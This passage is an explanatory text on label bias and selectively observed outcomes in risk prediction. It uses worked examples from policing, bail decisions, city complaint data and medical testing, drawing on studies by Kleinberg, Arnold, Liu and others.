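Much of the gap in arrest rates between Black and White offenders came from where the offences happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates.

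To see how this affects a risk score, suppose two cities have these arrest rates and racial mixes. Each city releases 1,000 people, and 40% of each racial group commit one more assault that the police hear about.

| | First city | Second city | Both cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people released | 890 | 570 | 1,460 |
| White people released | 110 | 430 | 540 |
| True reoffending rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
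| Re-arrest rate, Black people | 10.4% | 21.6% | 14.8% |
| Re-arrest rate, White people | 10.4% | 21.6% | 19.3% |

A model given each person's race but not the city would rate White people as higher risk, although everyone's risk is the same. Black defendants' lower scores, which may look like leniency, also reflect crimes against Black victims that police did not solve, because most assaults have a victim of the same race as the offender.

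Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help investigators. Heavy use of street stops is one cause of that distrust, so policing some offences too heavily could lead to missing arrests for others. The data don't include who cooperated with investigators, so they can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

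After the researchers also adjusted for circumstances such as weapons, injuries and the victim's relationship to the offender, the remaining link between race and arrest varied in size, and sometimes in direction, depending on which incidents they gave most weight. So a developer can't correct arrest labels by multiplying each race's arrests by a fixed number.

Some police agencies may not submit incidents that end without an arrest, which would make their arrest rates look high and distort the comparison between cities. Offences that the police never learned of are missing from every city's records.

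### A feature that makes predictions worse

Adding each person's city as a feature would remove the false difference between races in the last example. But *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that adding a feature can make predictions of the true outcome worse, even as it improves predictions of the label.

The same arrest record reflects different amounts of offending in different places. Two past arrests represent about eight assaults in a city where police make an arrest in 26% of cases, but fewer than four in a city where they make one in 54%. People with two past arrests in the low-arrest city have therefore probably offended more often than those in the high-arrest city, and may be more likely to offend again. Suppose 40% of them will, compared with 30% in the high-arrest city.

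| People with two past arrests | Low-arrest city | High-arrest city |
|---|---|---|
| True reoffending rate | 40% | 30% |
| Re-arrest rate | 10.4% | 16.2% |
| Predicted without the city | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Predicted with the city | 10.4% | 16.2% |

When each city has the same number of people, adding city as an input makes the model's predictions match the re-arrest rates exactly. But its AUC for reoffending falls from 0.50 to 0.45, because it ranks the safer group as more dangerous. The average squared difference between predicted and true risk rises from 0.050 to 0.053.

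To state the condition in general, let *Z* be the extra feature and *X* the features the model already has. The two models predict

Ŷ<sub>*X*</sub> = E(Ỹ | *X*) and Ŷ<sub>*X*,*Z*</sub> = E(Ỹ | *X*, *Z*).

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that if

Cov(Ŷ<sub>*X*,*Z*</sub>, *Y* | *X*) ≤ 0,

then the model without *Z* has a mean squared error for *Y* at least as low as the model with it. Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. If the prediction is linear in *Z*, as it always is for a yes-or-no feature, it is enough that

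sign Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*) = −sign Cov(Ỹ, *Z* | *X*).

A developer should leave out a feature if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is associated with more recorded positives but fewer true ones, or the reverse. Their proof also implies that even when the recorded and true differences point the same way, adding a yes-or-no feature raises the squared error whenever the recorded difference is more than twice the true one.

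A developer can calculate the recorded difference from the data but has to assume the true one. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrated this with 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. Their basic model used age and past arrests, and a second model added whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Since nobody knew who had really reoffended, they simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. The basic model did better if people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than otherwise similar people, and the larger model did better if they were sufficiently more likely to. The choice between the models therefore depends on an assumption that the simulation can't test.

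They also returned to the health algorithm that predicted cost, using synthetic data modelled on the original records. One model predicted cost from 150 features, and another used only the 128 that remained without demographics and past spending. The smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the next year, whatever the size of the programme, and selected more Black patients. The comparison removed 22 features at once, so it doesn't show which of them made the larger model perform worse.

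The result doesn't justify dropping group or location features in general. Adding race improved the predictions when family histories were missing but cancer diagnoses were complete. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also proved that extra features can't hurt on average if the label differs from the truth only by independent random noise.

### Crime hot spots in Bogotá

Police departments also use software to predict where crime will happen. Critics have shown that training it on arrests can create a feedback loop, in which patrols lead to arrests and arrests lead to more patrols. PredPol, a large American vendor, replied that it doesn't use arrest data, and the maker of HunchLab, a rival product, said it relied on crimes reported by victims.

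Akpinar and colleagues examined whether victims' reports are any safer to use. They drew on a survey that asked roughly 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, whether they had been victims of a crime in the first half of 2014 and whether they had reported it. The share of people who had been victims ranged from 5% to 18% across the city's 19 urban districts, and the share of victims who had gone to the police ranged from 13% to 33%.

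The researchers simulated six years of crime to match these figures, then deleted crimes at each district's rate of non-reporting. They trained a model similar to PredPol's published model on the remaining crimes. Each day, the model selected the 50 one-square-kilometre cells with the most predicted crime as hot spots.

When trained on all crimes, the model put about the right number of hot spots in every district. When trained on reported crimes, it gave Usaquén, where 13% of victims report, only a fifth of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where 28% report, got about a quarter more than it should have. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% report, a cell had to have on average 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to count as a hot spot. Because the number of hot spots is fixed, each one the model misses in one district adds police attention somewhere else.

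Dividing each district's predictions by its reporting rate brought the number of hot spots closer to the true number, but the model often still chose the wrong cells. A single correction for the whole district can't distinguish cells without crime from cells where no one reported it. Suppose a cell has ten crimes. If 13% of victims report, there is a 25% chance that the police hear of none of them, and dividing zero by 13% still gives zero. If 33% report, that chance is only 2%.

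The setup otherwise favoured the software, because the model had the same form as the process that generated the crimes. A simpler model based on moving averages gave similar results. However, the simulation leaves out any effect of patrols on crime or on victims' willingness to report it.

Using such a survey would be harder for a police department than it was in the simulation. If the interviewers spread their 10,000 interviews evenly, they found only about 65 victims per district, which gives each reporting rate a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Some of the spread between 13% and 33% may therefore be due to chance. People who distrust officials may also refuse to answer a survey, so both measures would miss them. Patrols also go where crimes happen, but the survey grouped victims by where they live.

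The districts that lost hot spots were not all poor. Usaquén, which had the lowest reporting rate, is one of the wealthiest. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that its rate may be low because it has more burglary and theft, which victims may see as less serious. They also cite an American study in which victims were most likely to report an assault when both victim and offender were Black. A developer who assumed that disadvantaged groups report less could therefore correct the data in the wrong direction.

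Later work has not always allowed for such differences. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which covers Baltimore, acknowledges that it treats the crimes in its database as all the crimes that occurred and uses one reporting rate for every neighbourhood. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas. It warns that an unusual pattern is not an estimate of missing crime. If victims in all the similar areas did not report crimes, no area would stand out.

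### Measuring reporting speed from repeated complaints

Many American cities have a phone line or app, often called 311, for complaints about fallen trees, potholes or rats. As with diagnoses, a low count could mean few incidents or poor reporting.

*Graph-Based Prediction Models for Data Debiasing* (Wu, Jiang and Xie, 2025) separates reporting rates from numbers of incidents by assuming that reporting rates are similar in neighbouring or otherwise similar areas, and that an area's features largely explain its number of incidents. The first assumption could hide a neglected area surrounded by well-served ones. In Bogotá, for instance, the reporting rate in Chapinero was 28%, more than twice the rate in neighbouring Usaquén.

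Several people often report the same fallen tree, and most analyses discard the duplicate reports. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses them. The first report proves that the incident exists, and the later ones show how quickly people in that neighbourhood report an incident once it exists.

Suppose residents report each incident at an average rate of *λ* times a day for as long as it lasts. The average wait before the first report is then 1/*λ* days. The city doesn't know when the tree fell, so the researchers start counting just after the first report and stop when the city inspects or repairs the damage, or after a fixed period such as 100 days. The estimate is

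*λ* = (reports after the first one) / (total days of observation),

added up over all known incidents of the same type.

| | First neighbourhood | Second neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Known incidents | 100 | 100 |
| Total days of observation | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reports after the first | 200 | 50 |
| Reports per incident per day | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Average wait for a first report | 5 days | 20 days |
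| Chance that nobody reports an incident lasting ten days | 14% | 61% |

Both neighbourhoods have 100 known incidents, but the second probably has many more that nobody reported. The last row is e<sup>−10*λ*</sup>, the chance of no reports in ten days at a daily rate of *λ*.

The count must exclude the first report because every known incident has one, however slow the neighbours are to report. The stopping time also matters, because stopping just before each second report would always give a count of zero. Liu and colleagues proved that the estimate remains valid if the stopping time depends on the reporting rate only through the reports received so far. The estimate is therefore still valid when an inspector comes sooner because many people called.

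The calculation assumes that reports arrive independently and at a constant rate, that the incident lasts until the counting stops, and that the city can tell when two reports concern the same incident. If residents don't call once they know a neighbour has, the estimated wait will be too long. Liu and colleagues also removed repeat calls by the same person, using anonymised caller details from New York's parks department.

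A more basic limit is that the calculation leaves out incidents that nobody reports. Suppose half of a neighbourhood's fallen trees lie on busy streets, where people report each one an average of 0.4 times a day, and half lie where nobody reports anything. The method would estimate an average wait of 2.5 days for a first report, although half the trees are never reported. It can estimate how many incidents residents miss by chance, but not how many are of a kind they always ignore.

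Liu and colleagues applied the method to more than 100,000 reports in New York and 900,000 in Chicago. Residents reported hazardous incidents faster, as one would expect. For similar incidents, the reporting rate in downtown Manhattan was three times that in Queens. Across New York, denser or richer neighbourhoods had higher rates, as did those with more college graduates or White residents. They also validated the method on storms, for which they knew roughly when the damage occurred.

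### New York's complaints and inspections

Inspections can reveal problems that nobody reports. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combines 9,615,863 complaints from New York residents with 1,041,415 government inspections between 2021 and 2023. The complaints cover 139 types of incident in 2,292 census tracts (small areas with a few thousand residents). The inspections cover five of those types: streets, parks, rodents, food businesses and consumer complaints. A breakdown by type lists only about 386,000 inspection ratings, perhaps because the researchers averaged some inspections and removed others.

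To get ratings that didn't depend on who complained, the researchers tried to exclude inspections that followed a complaint. The rodent data don't give the reason for a visit, but inspectors on routine rounds check many buildings on the same block, so the researchers kept inspections only from tracts with at least the median number of inspections that week. This filter could still include a tract where many residents complained at once.

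Their model is a graph neural network, which shares information between neighbouring tracts. It learns a list of numbers for each tract and each incident type, and combines the two lists to predict an inspection rating *r*, where a higher rating means better conditions. The chance of a complaint then depends on the rating and on the tract's demographic features *X*:

P(complaint) = *σ*(*αr* + *θX*),

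where *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The coefficient *α* measures how strongly residents respond to conditions, and *θ* measures how their reporting differs at equal conditions. The inspected places make it possible to estimate *α* and *θ*, which the model then uses where there was no inspection.

Balachandar and colleagues trained the model on 18 months of data and tested it on the following six, repeating this for 13 overlapping two-year periods.

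| Model trained on | Correlation with inspection ratings | Correlation with complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints and inspections | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Inspections only | 0.52 | – |
| Complaints only | 0.10 | 0.54 |

The large improvement in correlation, from 0.10 to 0.53, is relative to a model trained without inspections. Adding 9.6 million complaints to the inspections improved the correlation by only about 0.01, which is within the margin of error. A city that judged the models by how well they predict complaints would choose the one that predicts the condition of its streets least accurately.

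The test may also favour the models trained on inspections. The researchers assumed that a rating stays the same until the next inspection, and the city rates each street only about once a year. Some ratings in the test period may therefore come from inspections that were also used to train the models.

Complaints were more useful when inspections were scarce, but only for rodents. As the researchers removed more rodent inspections, the accuracy of the model trained only on inspections fell towards chance, while the combined model kept much of its accuracy. For the other four types, complaints barely predicted conditions. The rodent result may not hold elsewhere. Balachandar and colleagues cite a 2018 study in Washington, D.C., in which residents' complaints about rodents did not accurately predict what inspectors found.

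The model also estimates which neighbourhoods produce more complaints under the same conditions. The table uses the model's coefficients to show how the odds of a complaint change when a feature is one standard deviation higher, averaged over the five inspected types.

| Feature of the neighbourhood | Considered alone | Considered with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Population density | +28% | +16% |
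| Median income | +19% | −12% |
| Share with a bachelor's degree | +17% | +26% |
| Share of households renting | +12% | +19% |
| Median age | +11% | +17% |
| White share of residents | +10% | −7% |

Conditions that are one standard deviation worse raise the odds by about 22%, so differences in income can affect complaints almost as much as differences in the streets.

The signs for income and White residents change when all the features are in the model together. At equal conditions, richer neighbourhoods complain more than poorer ones, but not more than poorer ones with the same education, density, age and other features. The first column is more relevant to a city deciding where complaints understate the need for repairs, because it describes neighbourhoods as they are. It also agrees with the results of Liu and colleagues, who used repeated reports instead of inspections. The second column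 is a reason not to conclude that income itself makes people complain.

These comparisons depend on the inspections being a fair standard. Balachandar and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors may rate the same conditions differently. If inspectors also choose which businesses to visit based on earlier trouble, or are more lenient in some neighbourhoods, the model will wrongly attribute part of the resulting difference to residents' behaviour.

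For the 134 types without inspections, the model assumes that residents' reporting habits are the average of those for the five inspected types. In a simulation where reporting habits were similar across types, this assumption improved predictions for types without inspections, especially rare ones. The real data can't confirm this improvement, because there are no inspection ratings for noise, missed rubbish collections or broken heating.

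## Natural experiments from decision-makers who differ

A city inspector can visit a street that nobody complained about, but nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. However, another judge might have released a very similar defendant. If a court assigns cases at random, every judge gets much the same mix of defendants, even in characteristics that nobody recorded. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and a lenient judge releases 90. The lenient judge would have released at least 30 of the strict judge's 40 detainees, and the lenient judge's records show how often people like them came back for trial.

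*Leniency Designs* (2025), a manual for such studies, notes that experts often agree and that the systematic differences between them show up in close calls. The design requires that defendants be assigned to judges by chance and that the judge affect the outcome only through the decision under study. The second condition would fail if lenient judges also sent more reminders of court dates. A judge with few cases may also look lenient only because of an easy caseload, so the manual recommends an estimator that leaves out a defendant's own case when calculating the judge's leniency.

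### Contraction

In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed contraction, which compares a model with human decision-makers without guessing any missing outcomes. It starts with the people the most lenient judge released. To evaluate a stricter policy, the researcher removes those the model rates riskiest until only as many remain as that policy would release, then counts the failures among them.

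Suppose two judges each have 100 defendants, and a court wants to know how well a model would do if it released 80.

| | Released | Failed to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 15 |
| Lenient judge's releases without the model's ten riskiest | 80 | 12 |

Six of the ten people the model removed had failed to appear, so 12 failures remain. The strict judge released the same number of people, and 15 of them failed to appear. This comparison uses only observed outcomes, and it is valid even if the judges relied on unrecorded information, as long as their caseloads are comparable.

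Contraction can't evaluate a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge. To find out what would happen if the court released 95 people, we would need the outcomes of five people whom even the most lenient judge detained. If no judge releases more than half of defendants, contraction can only evaluate policies that release half or fewer. It also scores the model only on the most lenient judge's cases, so that judge needs a large caseload.

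Contraction also evaluates the model and the lenient judge together rather than the model alone. If the model made every decision, it would detain the 20 defendants it ranked riskiest out of all 100. If only six of the judge's ten detainees were among those 20, the model would release the other four, and nobody knows what those four would have done if released.

### Bail in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used this approach to study bail in New York City. The group's 2017 working paper describes data on 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. It analysed 554,689 of them and kept the rest for a final test. Judges released 73.6% of the analysed defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court. The model predicted failure to appear from age, current charge and criminal record.

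In New York, the judge who hears a case depends on who is working that day rather than on a formal lottery, so the researchers compared judges only within the same courthouse, month and day of the week. Within these groups, defendants' predicted risk was no more related to the judge's leniency than expected by chance.

The researchers then sorted judges into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants. The table compares each stricter fifth with what the model could have achieved by choosing additional defendants to detain from those the most lenient fifth released.

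| Judges | Extra people detained | Fewer failures, judges' choices | Fewer failures, model's choices | Extra detentions the model needs to match the judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second fifth | 6.6 points | 9.9% | 20.1% | 2.8 points |
| Third fifth | 9.6 points | 13.7% | 26.9% | 4.2 points |
| Fourth fifth | 13.5 points | 20.6% | 34.9% | 6.8 points |
| Strictest fifth | 22.3 points | 30.7% | 49.8% | 11.2 points |

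Judges in the second fifth could have drawn all their extra detainees from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from there. So the stricter judges were not simply detaining the next defendants in the model's risk ranking. A later analysis by Ashesh Rambachan also found errors, though not in every judge. It estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to the Courthouse News article *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

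The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the model ranked all defendants and could also release people whom judges had jailed. The model cut failures to appear by 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail by 41.9% with the same number of failures. Contraction can't produce these figures, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records, which is the missing-at-random assumption.

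They tested how much this mattered by assuming that everyone the most lenient judges would have detained was certain to fail to appear. The working paper states that failures would still fall by 14.4%, but it lists rates of 11.34% of all defendants under the judges and 10.49% under the model, which imply a fall of 7.5%. The gain is much smaller by either figure, but it doesn't vanish, because most of it comes from jailing high-risk people whom the judges released and whose outcomes are known. All these figures assume that judges would follow the model's advice.

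The researchers trained a second model to predict, from the recorded features alone, whether judges would jail a defendant. Following its predictions would have prevented more failures than the judges' actual decisions did at the same detention rate. Judges also see things that the data leave out, such as a defendant's demeanour, but this information seems to have added more noise than insight to their decisions, at least in the cases on which judges differed.

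### Which outcome, and who goes to jail

New York law requires bail judges to consider only the risk that a defendant won't return to court. Failure to appear is a convenient label because a court knows whether a released defendant turned up. Re-arrest, by contrast, depends on what the police notice, as the comparison with crime surveys showed.

Judges may still care about new crimes. Ranking defendants by their risk of failing to appear would also have cut re-arrests by 11.1% and re-arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%. A model trained on those three offences would have cut re-arrests for them by 57.3% but failures to appear by only 3.4%. Both models improve on the judges by both measures, but the choice of label affects how much each outcome improves.

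The model didn't use race, but other features can reveal it. The researchers compared the jail population under several release rules, keeping the number of people detained the same.

| Release rule | Fewer failures to appear | Black share of people in jail | Black or Hispanic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | – | 57.3% | 88.9% |
| Model's ranking | 24.7% | 59.8% | 90.1% |
| Model with equal release rates for each group | 23.0% | 48.8% | 82.0% |

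Equal release rates reduced the gain by less than two percentage points. But we can't tell from the make-up of the jail whether a court treats two people of equal risk alike. To find out, we need to estimate each group's risk, including the risk of the people in jail.

### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everybody

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, define discrimination as a difference in release rates between Black and White defendants who would behave the same way if released. This includes differences that arise from apparently neutral features, such as a criminal record. Let *Y* be 1 if a defendant would commit misconduct, meaning a failure to appear or a new arrest, and let *T* be 1 if the judge releases the defendant. For the people who would commit misconduct, the release rate in group *A* is

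P(*T* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *A*) = P(*Y* = 1, *T* = 1 | *A*) / P(*Y* = 1 | *A*).

This is the detection rate with release in place of a test. The numerator is the share of the group that the judge released and that then committed misconduct, which can be calculated from the records. The denominator is the share that would commit misconduct if the judge released everyone, which can't be observed because no judge does so.

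Arnold and colleagues estimate it by extrapolation. More lenient judges usually have higher misconduct rates among the people they release, because they also release riskier defendants. If we plot each judge's misconduct rate against the release rate and fit a line, its height at a release rate of 100% is an estimate of the group's average risk. For the first group in the table below, the line is

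misconduct rate = 0.6 + 0.22 × release rate,

with both rates in percent, so it reaches 22.6% when everyone goes free.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Four judges' release rates | 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% | 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% |
| Misconduct among people they released | 14.0%, 15.8%, 18.0%, 20.6% | 14.0%, 15.8%, 18.0%, 20.6% |
| Average risk, straight line | 22.6% | 27.0% |
| Average risk, curve | 23.6% | 30.8% |
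| Average risk, no assumption about shape | 18.5% to 28.5% | 14.4% to 44.4% |

The straight line misses each judge's rate by 0.2 points, which chance could easily explain, while a gently rising curve fits all four exactly. Judges' records would rarely be precise enough to show which is right. The choice between them changes the first group's estimated risk by one point and the second group's by almost four, because the second group's line extends three times as far past the last judge. The estimate is therefore least certain for the group that judges release least. The last row gives the worst-case bounds from the most lenient judge's records.

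We can now compare one judge's treatment of the two races. The average risks in this example are made up, but in practice they would come from the extrapolation.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Released | 800 | 700 |
| Released and then committed misconduct | 120 | 125 |
| Estimated average risk | 20% | 25% |
| Release rate, people who would commit misconduct | 120 of 200 (60%) | 125 of 250 (50%) |
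| Release rate, people who would not | 680 of 800 (85%) | 575 of 750 (77%) |

The judge releases White defendants 10 percentage points more often than Black defendants. When we compare only people who would behave the same way, the gap is 10 points among those who would commit misconduct and 8.3 points among those who would not. The average, weighted by how common each type is, is 8.7 points, so most of the original gap is discrimination in this sense. If a different curve had put Black defendants' average risk at 30%, the estimate would be 6.7 points.

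In New York, judges released White defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. Arnold and colleagues attribute 4.2 points of this gap, or 62%, to discrimination, and call this their most conservative estimate. They report that the main finding holds under different extrapolation methods. They also estimate that at least 87% of judges treated Black and White defendants of equal risk differently.

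Because misconduct includes new arrests, any gaps in police records affect the method's estimates. If police arrest Black defendants more often for the same behaviour, the estimated risk of Black defendants will be too high, and the analysis will attribute too much of the release gap to risk. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that such policing may contribute to the difference in measured risk, but they aim to isolate what happens at the bail hearing.

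### From measuring judges to building algorithms

The same extrapolation works for an algorithm's recommendations because it estimates the average risk that the records lack. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) found that an algorithm would release White defendants 8 percentage points more often than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This difference accounted for 77% of the racial gap in its recommendations. A simpler model, inspired by a widely used risk tool, discriminated to a similar degree.

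In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) trace the problem to inputs that differ by race among people who would behave the same way. Suppose that among defendants who would stay out of trouble, Black defendants have two past arrests on average and White defendants have one. An algorithm that adds risk for each arrest will give the Black defendants higher scores. To remove the difference, a developer must first measure it among everyone who would stay out of trouble, including people in jail, which again requires extrapolating from lenient judges. In the New York data, the corrected algorithms eliminated this form of discrimination. They also predicted more accurately, because the method corrects for the missing outcomes.

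A developer who can't observe those outcomes has to rely on the extrapolation both to build the algorithm and to check it, so an error in the shape of the line could make a biased algorithm look fair.

### Heart-attack tests that depend on the shift

Chance can decide which doctor is on duty when a patient arrives. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) used this in *Diagnosing Physician Error* to study testing for heart attack in emergency departments. They trained a model to predict which patients would test positive, then compared its predictions with doctors' decisions about whom to test.

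Doctors tested many patients whom the model rated low-risk, and these patients rarely benefited. Doctors also left many high-risk patients untested, and some of them later had serious heart problems or died. A hospital that simply ordered fewer tests would therefore cut some useless ones but would probably also miss more heart attacks.

Later heart problems are useful evidence because they can come to light even if nobody ordered a test. But they don't prove that a test would have helped. For example, a doctor may have known that a patient was too frail for treatment, or a death may have had another cause. So Mullainathan and Obermeyer also compared shifts on which doctors tested many patients with shifts on which they tested few. Extra testing helped patients at high predicted risk but not those at low risk, which supported both findings.

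An overall average could easily hide this benefit. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients are high-risk, and a shift with more testing lowers their death rate from 8% to 6%. If 1% of the other 900 die on either kind of shift, total deaths fall only from 17 to 15 per 1,000. Without a great many patients, a hospital couldn't distinguish that drop from chance and might conclude that the extra tests were useless.

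The comparison assumes that shifts with more testing don't also have better nurses, shorter queues or healthier patients. It provides little information about individual patients, since nobody can tell which untested patients would have tested positive, but it does suggest where missing labels are concentrated. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found signs that doctors give too much weight to conspicuous symptoms such as chest pain, so patients with less typical symptoms may be more likely to go untested.

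### When decision-makers also differ in skill

Many studies of this kind assume that decision-makers rank cases the same way and differ only in how strict they are. A strict judge would then detain everyone a lenient judge detains, and some others. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) challenged this assumption in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, a study of radiologists who looked for pneumonia on chest X-rays in the US veterans' health system.

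Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases. If radiologists differed only in threshold, those who diagnosed more often would miss fewer. Suppose two radiologists each read 1,000 X-rays, including 100 from patients with pneumonia. One diagnoses 100 patients and is right about 80, while the other diagnoses 150 and is right about 70. The second radiologist diagnoses more patients yet misses ten more cases, which a lower threshold alone can't explain. A less skilled radiologist may sensibly diagnose more people, because missing pneumonia is worse than a false alarm. Chan and colleagues estimated that differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in radiologists' decisions.

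Differences in skill between judges can bias an extrapolation. Suppose 20% of defendants would commit misconduct if released. A careful judge releases 60% of them, and 8% of those released commit misconduct. A careless judge detains 10% at random, so 20% of those released commit misconduct. Extending a line through these two points to a 100% release rate gives an estimate of 24%, although the true figure is 20%. If the lenient judge is more skilled, the estimate can be too low instead.

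Contraction has a related problem. It credits the model with the lenient judge's choices, so if that judge is unusually good at spotting danger from unrecorded signs, the model will look better than it would in another courtroom. Kleinberg and colleagues tested for this by training a model only on people the most lenient judges had released. If those judges were better at screening out dangerous people, the model would underestimate failures among people stricter judges released. Its predictions were about right, so the New York results probably don't depend on especially skilled lenient judges. However, the radiologists show that the assumption of similar skill needs checking each time.

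Some methods weaken the assumption that judges rank defendants alike. Arnold and colleagues don't require it, but they still assume how the relationship between release and misconduct rates extends to a release rate of 100%. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) describes Chan and colleagues' argument that the usual assumption amounts to treating all judges as equally skilled. The paper offers a weaker version that lets skill differ between judges with different recorded characteristics.

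*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a trade-off between precision and credibility. Estimating a single value for the risk of people with given features requires assuming that decision-makers use unrecorded information in a uniform way. Estimating a range doesn't require this assumption, and the range can be narrower when decision-makers differ more in whom they select.

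### People whom every decision-maker overlooks

Even the most lenient New York judges detained 17.1% of defendants. When lenient judges release defendants whom stricter judges would detain, those defendants' outcomes can be observed, but a defendant whom every judge would detain has no released counterpart. The medical equivalent is a patient whom no doctor would test.

In the earlier group of 1,000 people, 50 of the 100 people with chest pain have a heart condition, and so do 150 people with only tiredness. Four doctors each see a group like this. They test 20, 40, 60 and 80 of the patients with chest pain, chosen at random, and nobody else. Each doctor finds the condition in half of the patients tested, so the fitted line is flat and predicts that 50% of the whole group is sick, when the true figure is 20%.

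The doctors differ only in how many patients with chest pain they test, so their records contain no information about tiredness, even though their caseloads are comparable, their testing rates differ by a factor of four, and the line fits perfectly. Without the line, the busiest doctor's records are compatible with anything from 4% to 96% of the group being sick.

The same limit applies to the coma patients in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*. If every doctor withdraws life support when certain signs appear, no hospital will keep a patient with those signs on support long enough to show whether recovery was possible.

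## Following people who were never tested, and asking experts

If every doctor overlooks a kind of patient, comparing doctors can't show whether those patients were sick. Two other sources of evidence don't need a test result. One is what happens to untested patients later. Researchers used this to check the UK Biobank model's cancer predictions for unscreened women and to look for heart attacks that emergency doctors had missed. The other is the judgement of experts, who can read an untested patient's file and estimate what the outcome would have been.

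### Models that rank untested patients backwards

Schubert and colleagues used later events to evaluate models that check electrocardiograms for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. To confirm the syndrome, doctors usually need a catheterization, in which they thread a thin tube into the heart's arteries and take images.

The data came from the emergency department of an urban teaching hospital. In 2,437 visits, the patient had a catheterization within ten days. In another 65,854, the patient had neither a catheterization nor a stress test. The researchers took three existing neural networks for electrocardiograms and trained them further on the catheterized patients, to predict who would get a stent or bypass surgery within ten days.

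Nobody knows the state of the untested patients' arteries, so the researchers scored the models on how well they predicted major cardiac events in the 30 days after a visit. Such events followed 12.7% of the untested visits.

| Model | AUC for stent or bypass, catheterized | AUC for cardiac events, untested | AUC for death, untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-MEM | 0.770 | 0.478 | 0.442 |
| ECGFounder | 0.745 | 0.422 | 0.396 |
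| ECGFlow | 0.740 | 0.381 | 0.387 |

All three models did worse than chance among untested patients, so a hospital using ECGFlow to find overlooked patients would do better to reverse its ranking.

### How a normal trace comes to look dangerous

Schubert and colleagues reproduced the reversal in a simulation. Let *x* measure how abnormal a patient's trace looks, from 0 to 1. Some patients have a form of the disease that leaves no mark on the trace, and it is equally common at every *x*. Among everyone else, the chance of visible disease is

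0.05 + 0.30*x*.

Doctors also notice a warning sign, such as a worrying symptom, that the model never receives. It appears in 90% of patients with invisible disease and 10% of other patients. Doctors test 90% of the patients who have the sign. If a patient doesn't have it, the chance of a test depends on the trace:

0.05 + 0.85*x*.

Suppose 10% of patients have invisible disease. Among 10,000 patients with the lowest-risk trace (*x* = 0), 1,000 then have invisible disease. Of these, 900 have the warning sign, and doctors test 810 of those 900. Doctors also test 5 of the 100 without the sign, for a total of 815. Of the 9,000 patients without invisible disease, doctors test only 1,215. The table compares these 10,000 patients with 10,000 who have the highest-risk trace (*x* = 1).

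| | Lowest-risk trace, tested | Lowest-risk trace, untested | Highest-risk trace, tested | Highest-risk trace, untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,030 | 7,970 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Invisible disease | 815 | 185 | 900 | 100 |
| Visible disease | 61 | 389 | 2,835 | 315 |
| Share who are sick | 43.1% | 7.2% | 41.5% | 41.5% |

A model that learns perfectly from tested patients will predict a risk of about 43% for the lowest-risk trace and 41.5% for the highest. Among untested patients, the true risks are about 7% and 41.5%. The model overestimates the risk for untested patients with the lowest-risk trace because doctors tested most of the sick patients with that trace, prompted by a sign that isn't in the model's data, but few of the healthy ones. Doctors tested 90% of patients with the highest-risk trace whether or not they had the sign, so the tested patients are representative of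 everyone with that trace.

The same calculation works for any trace:

odds of invisible disease if tested = odds in everyone × P(*T* = 1 | *X*, invisible disease) / P(*T* = 1 | *X*, no invisible disease).

For the lowest-risk trace, the testing rates are 81.5% and 13.5%, so testing multiplies the odds by six.

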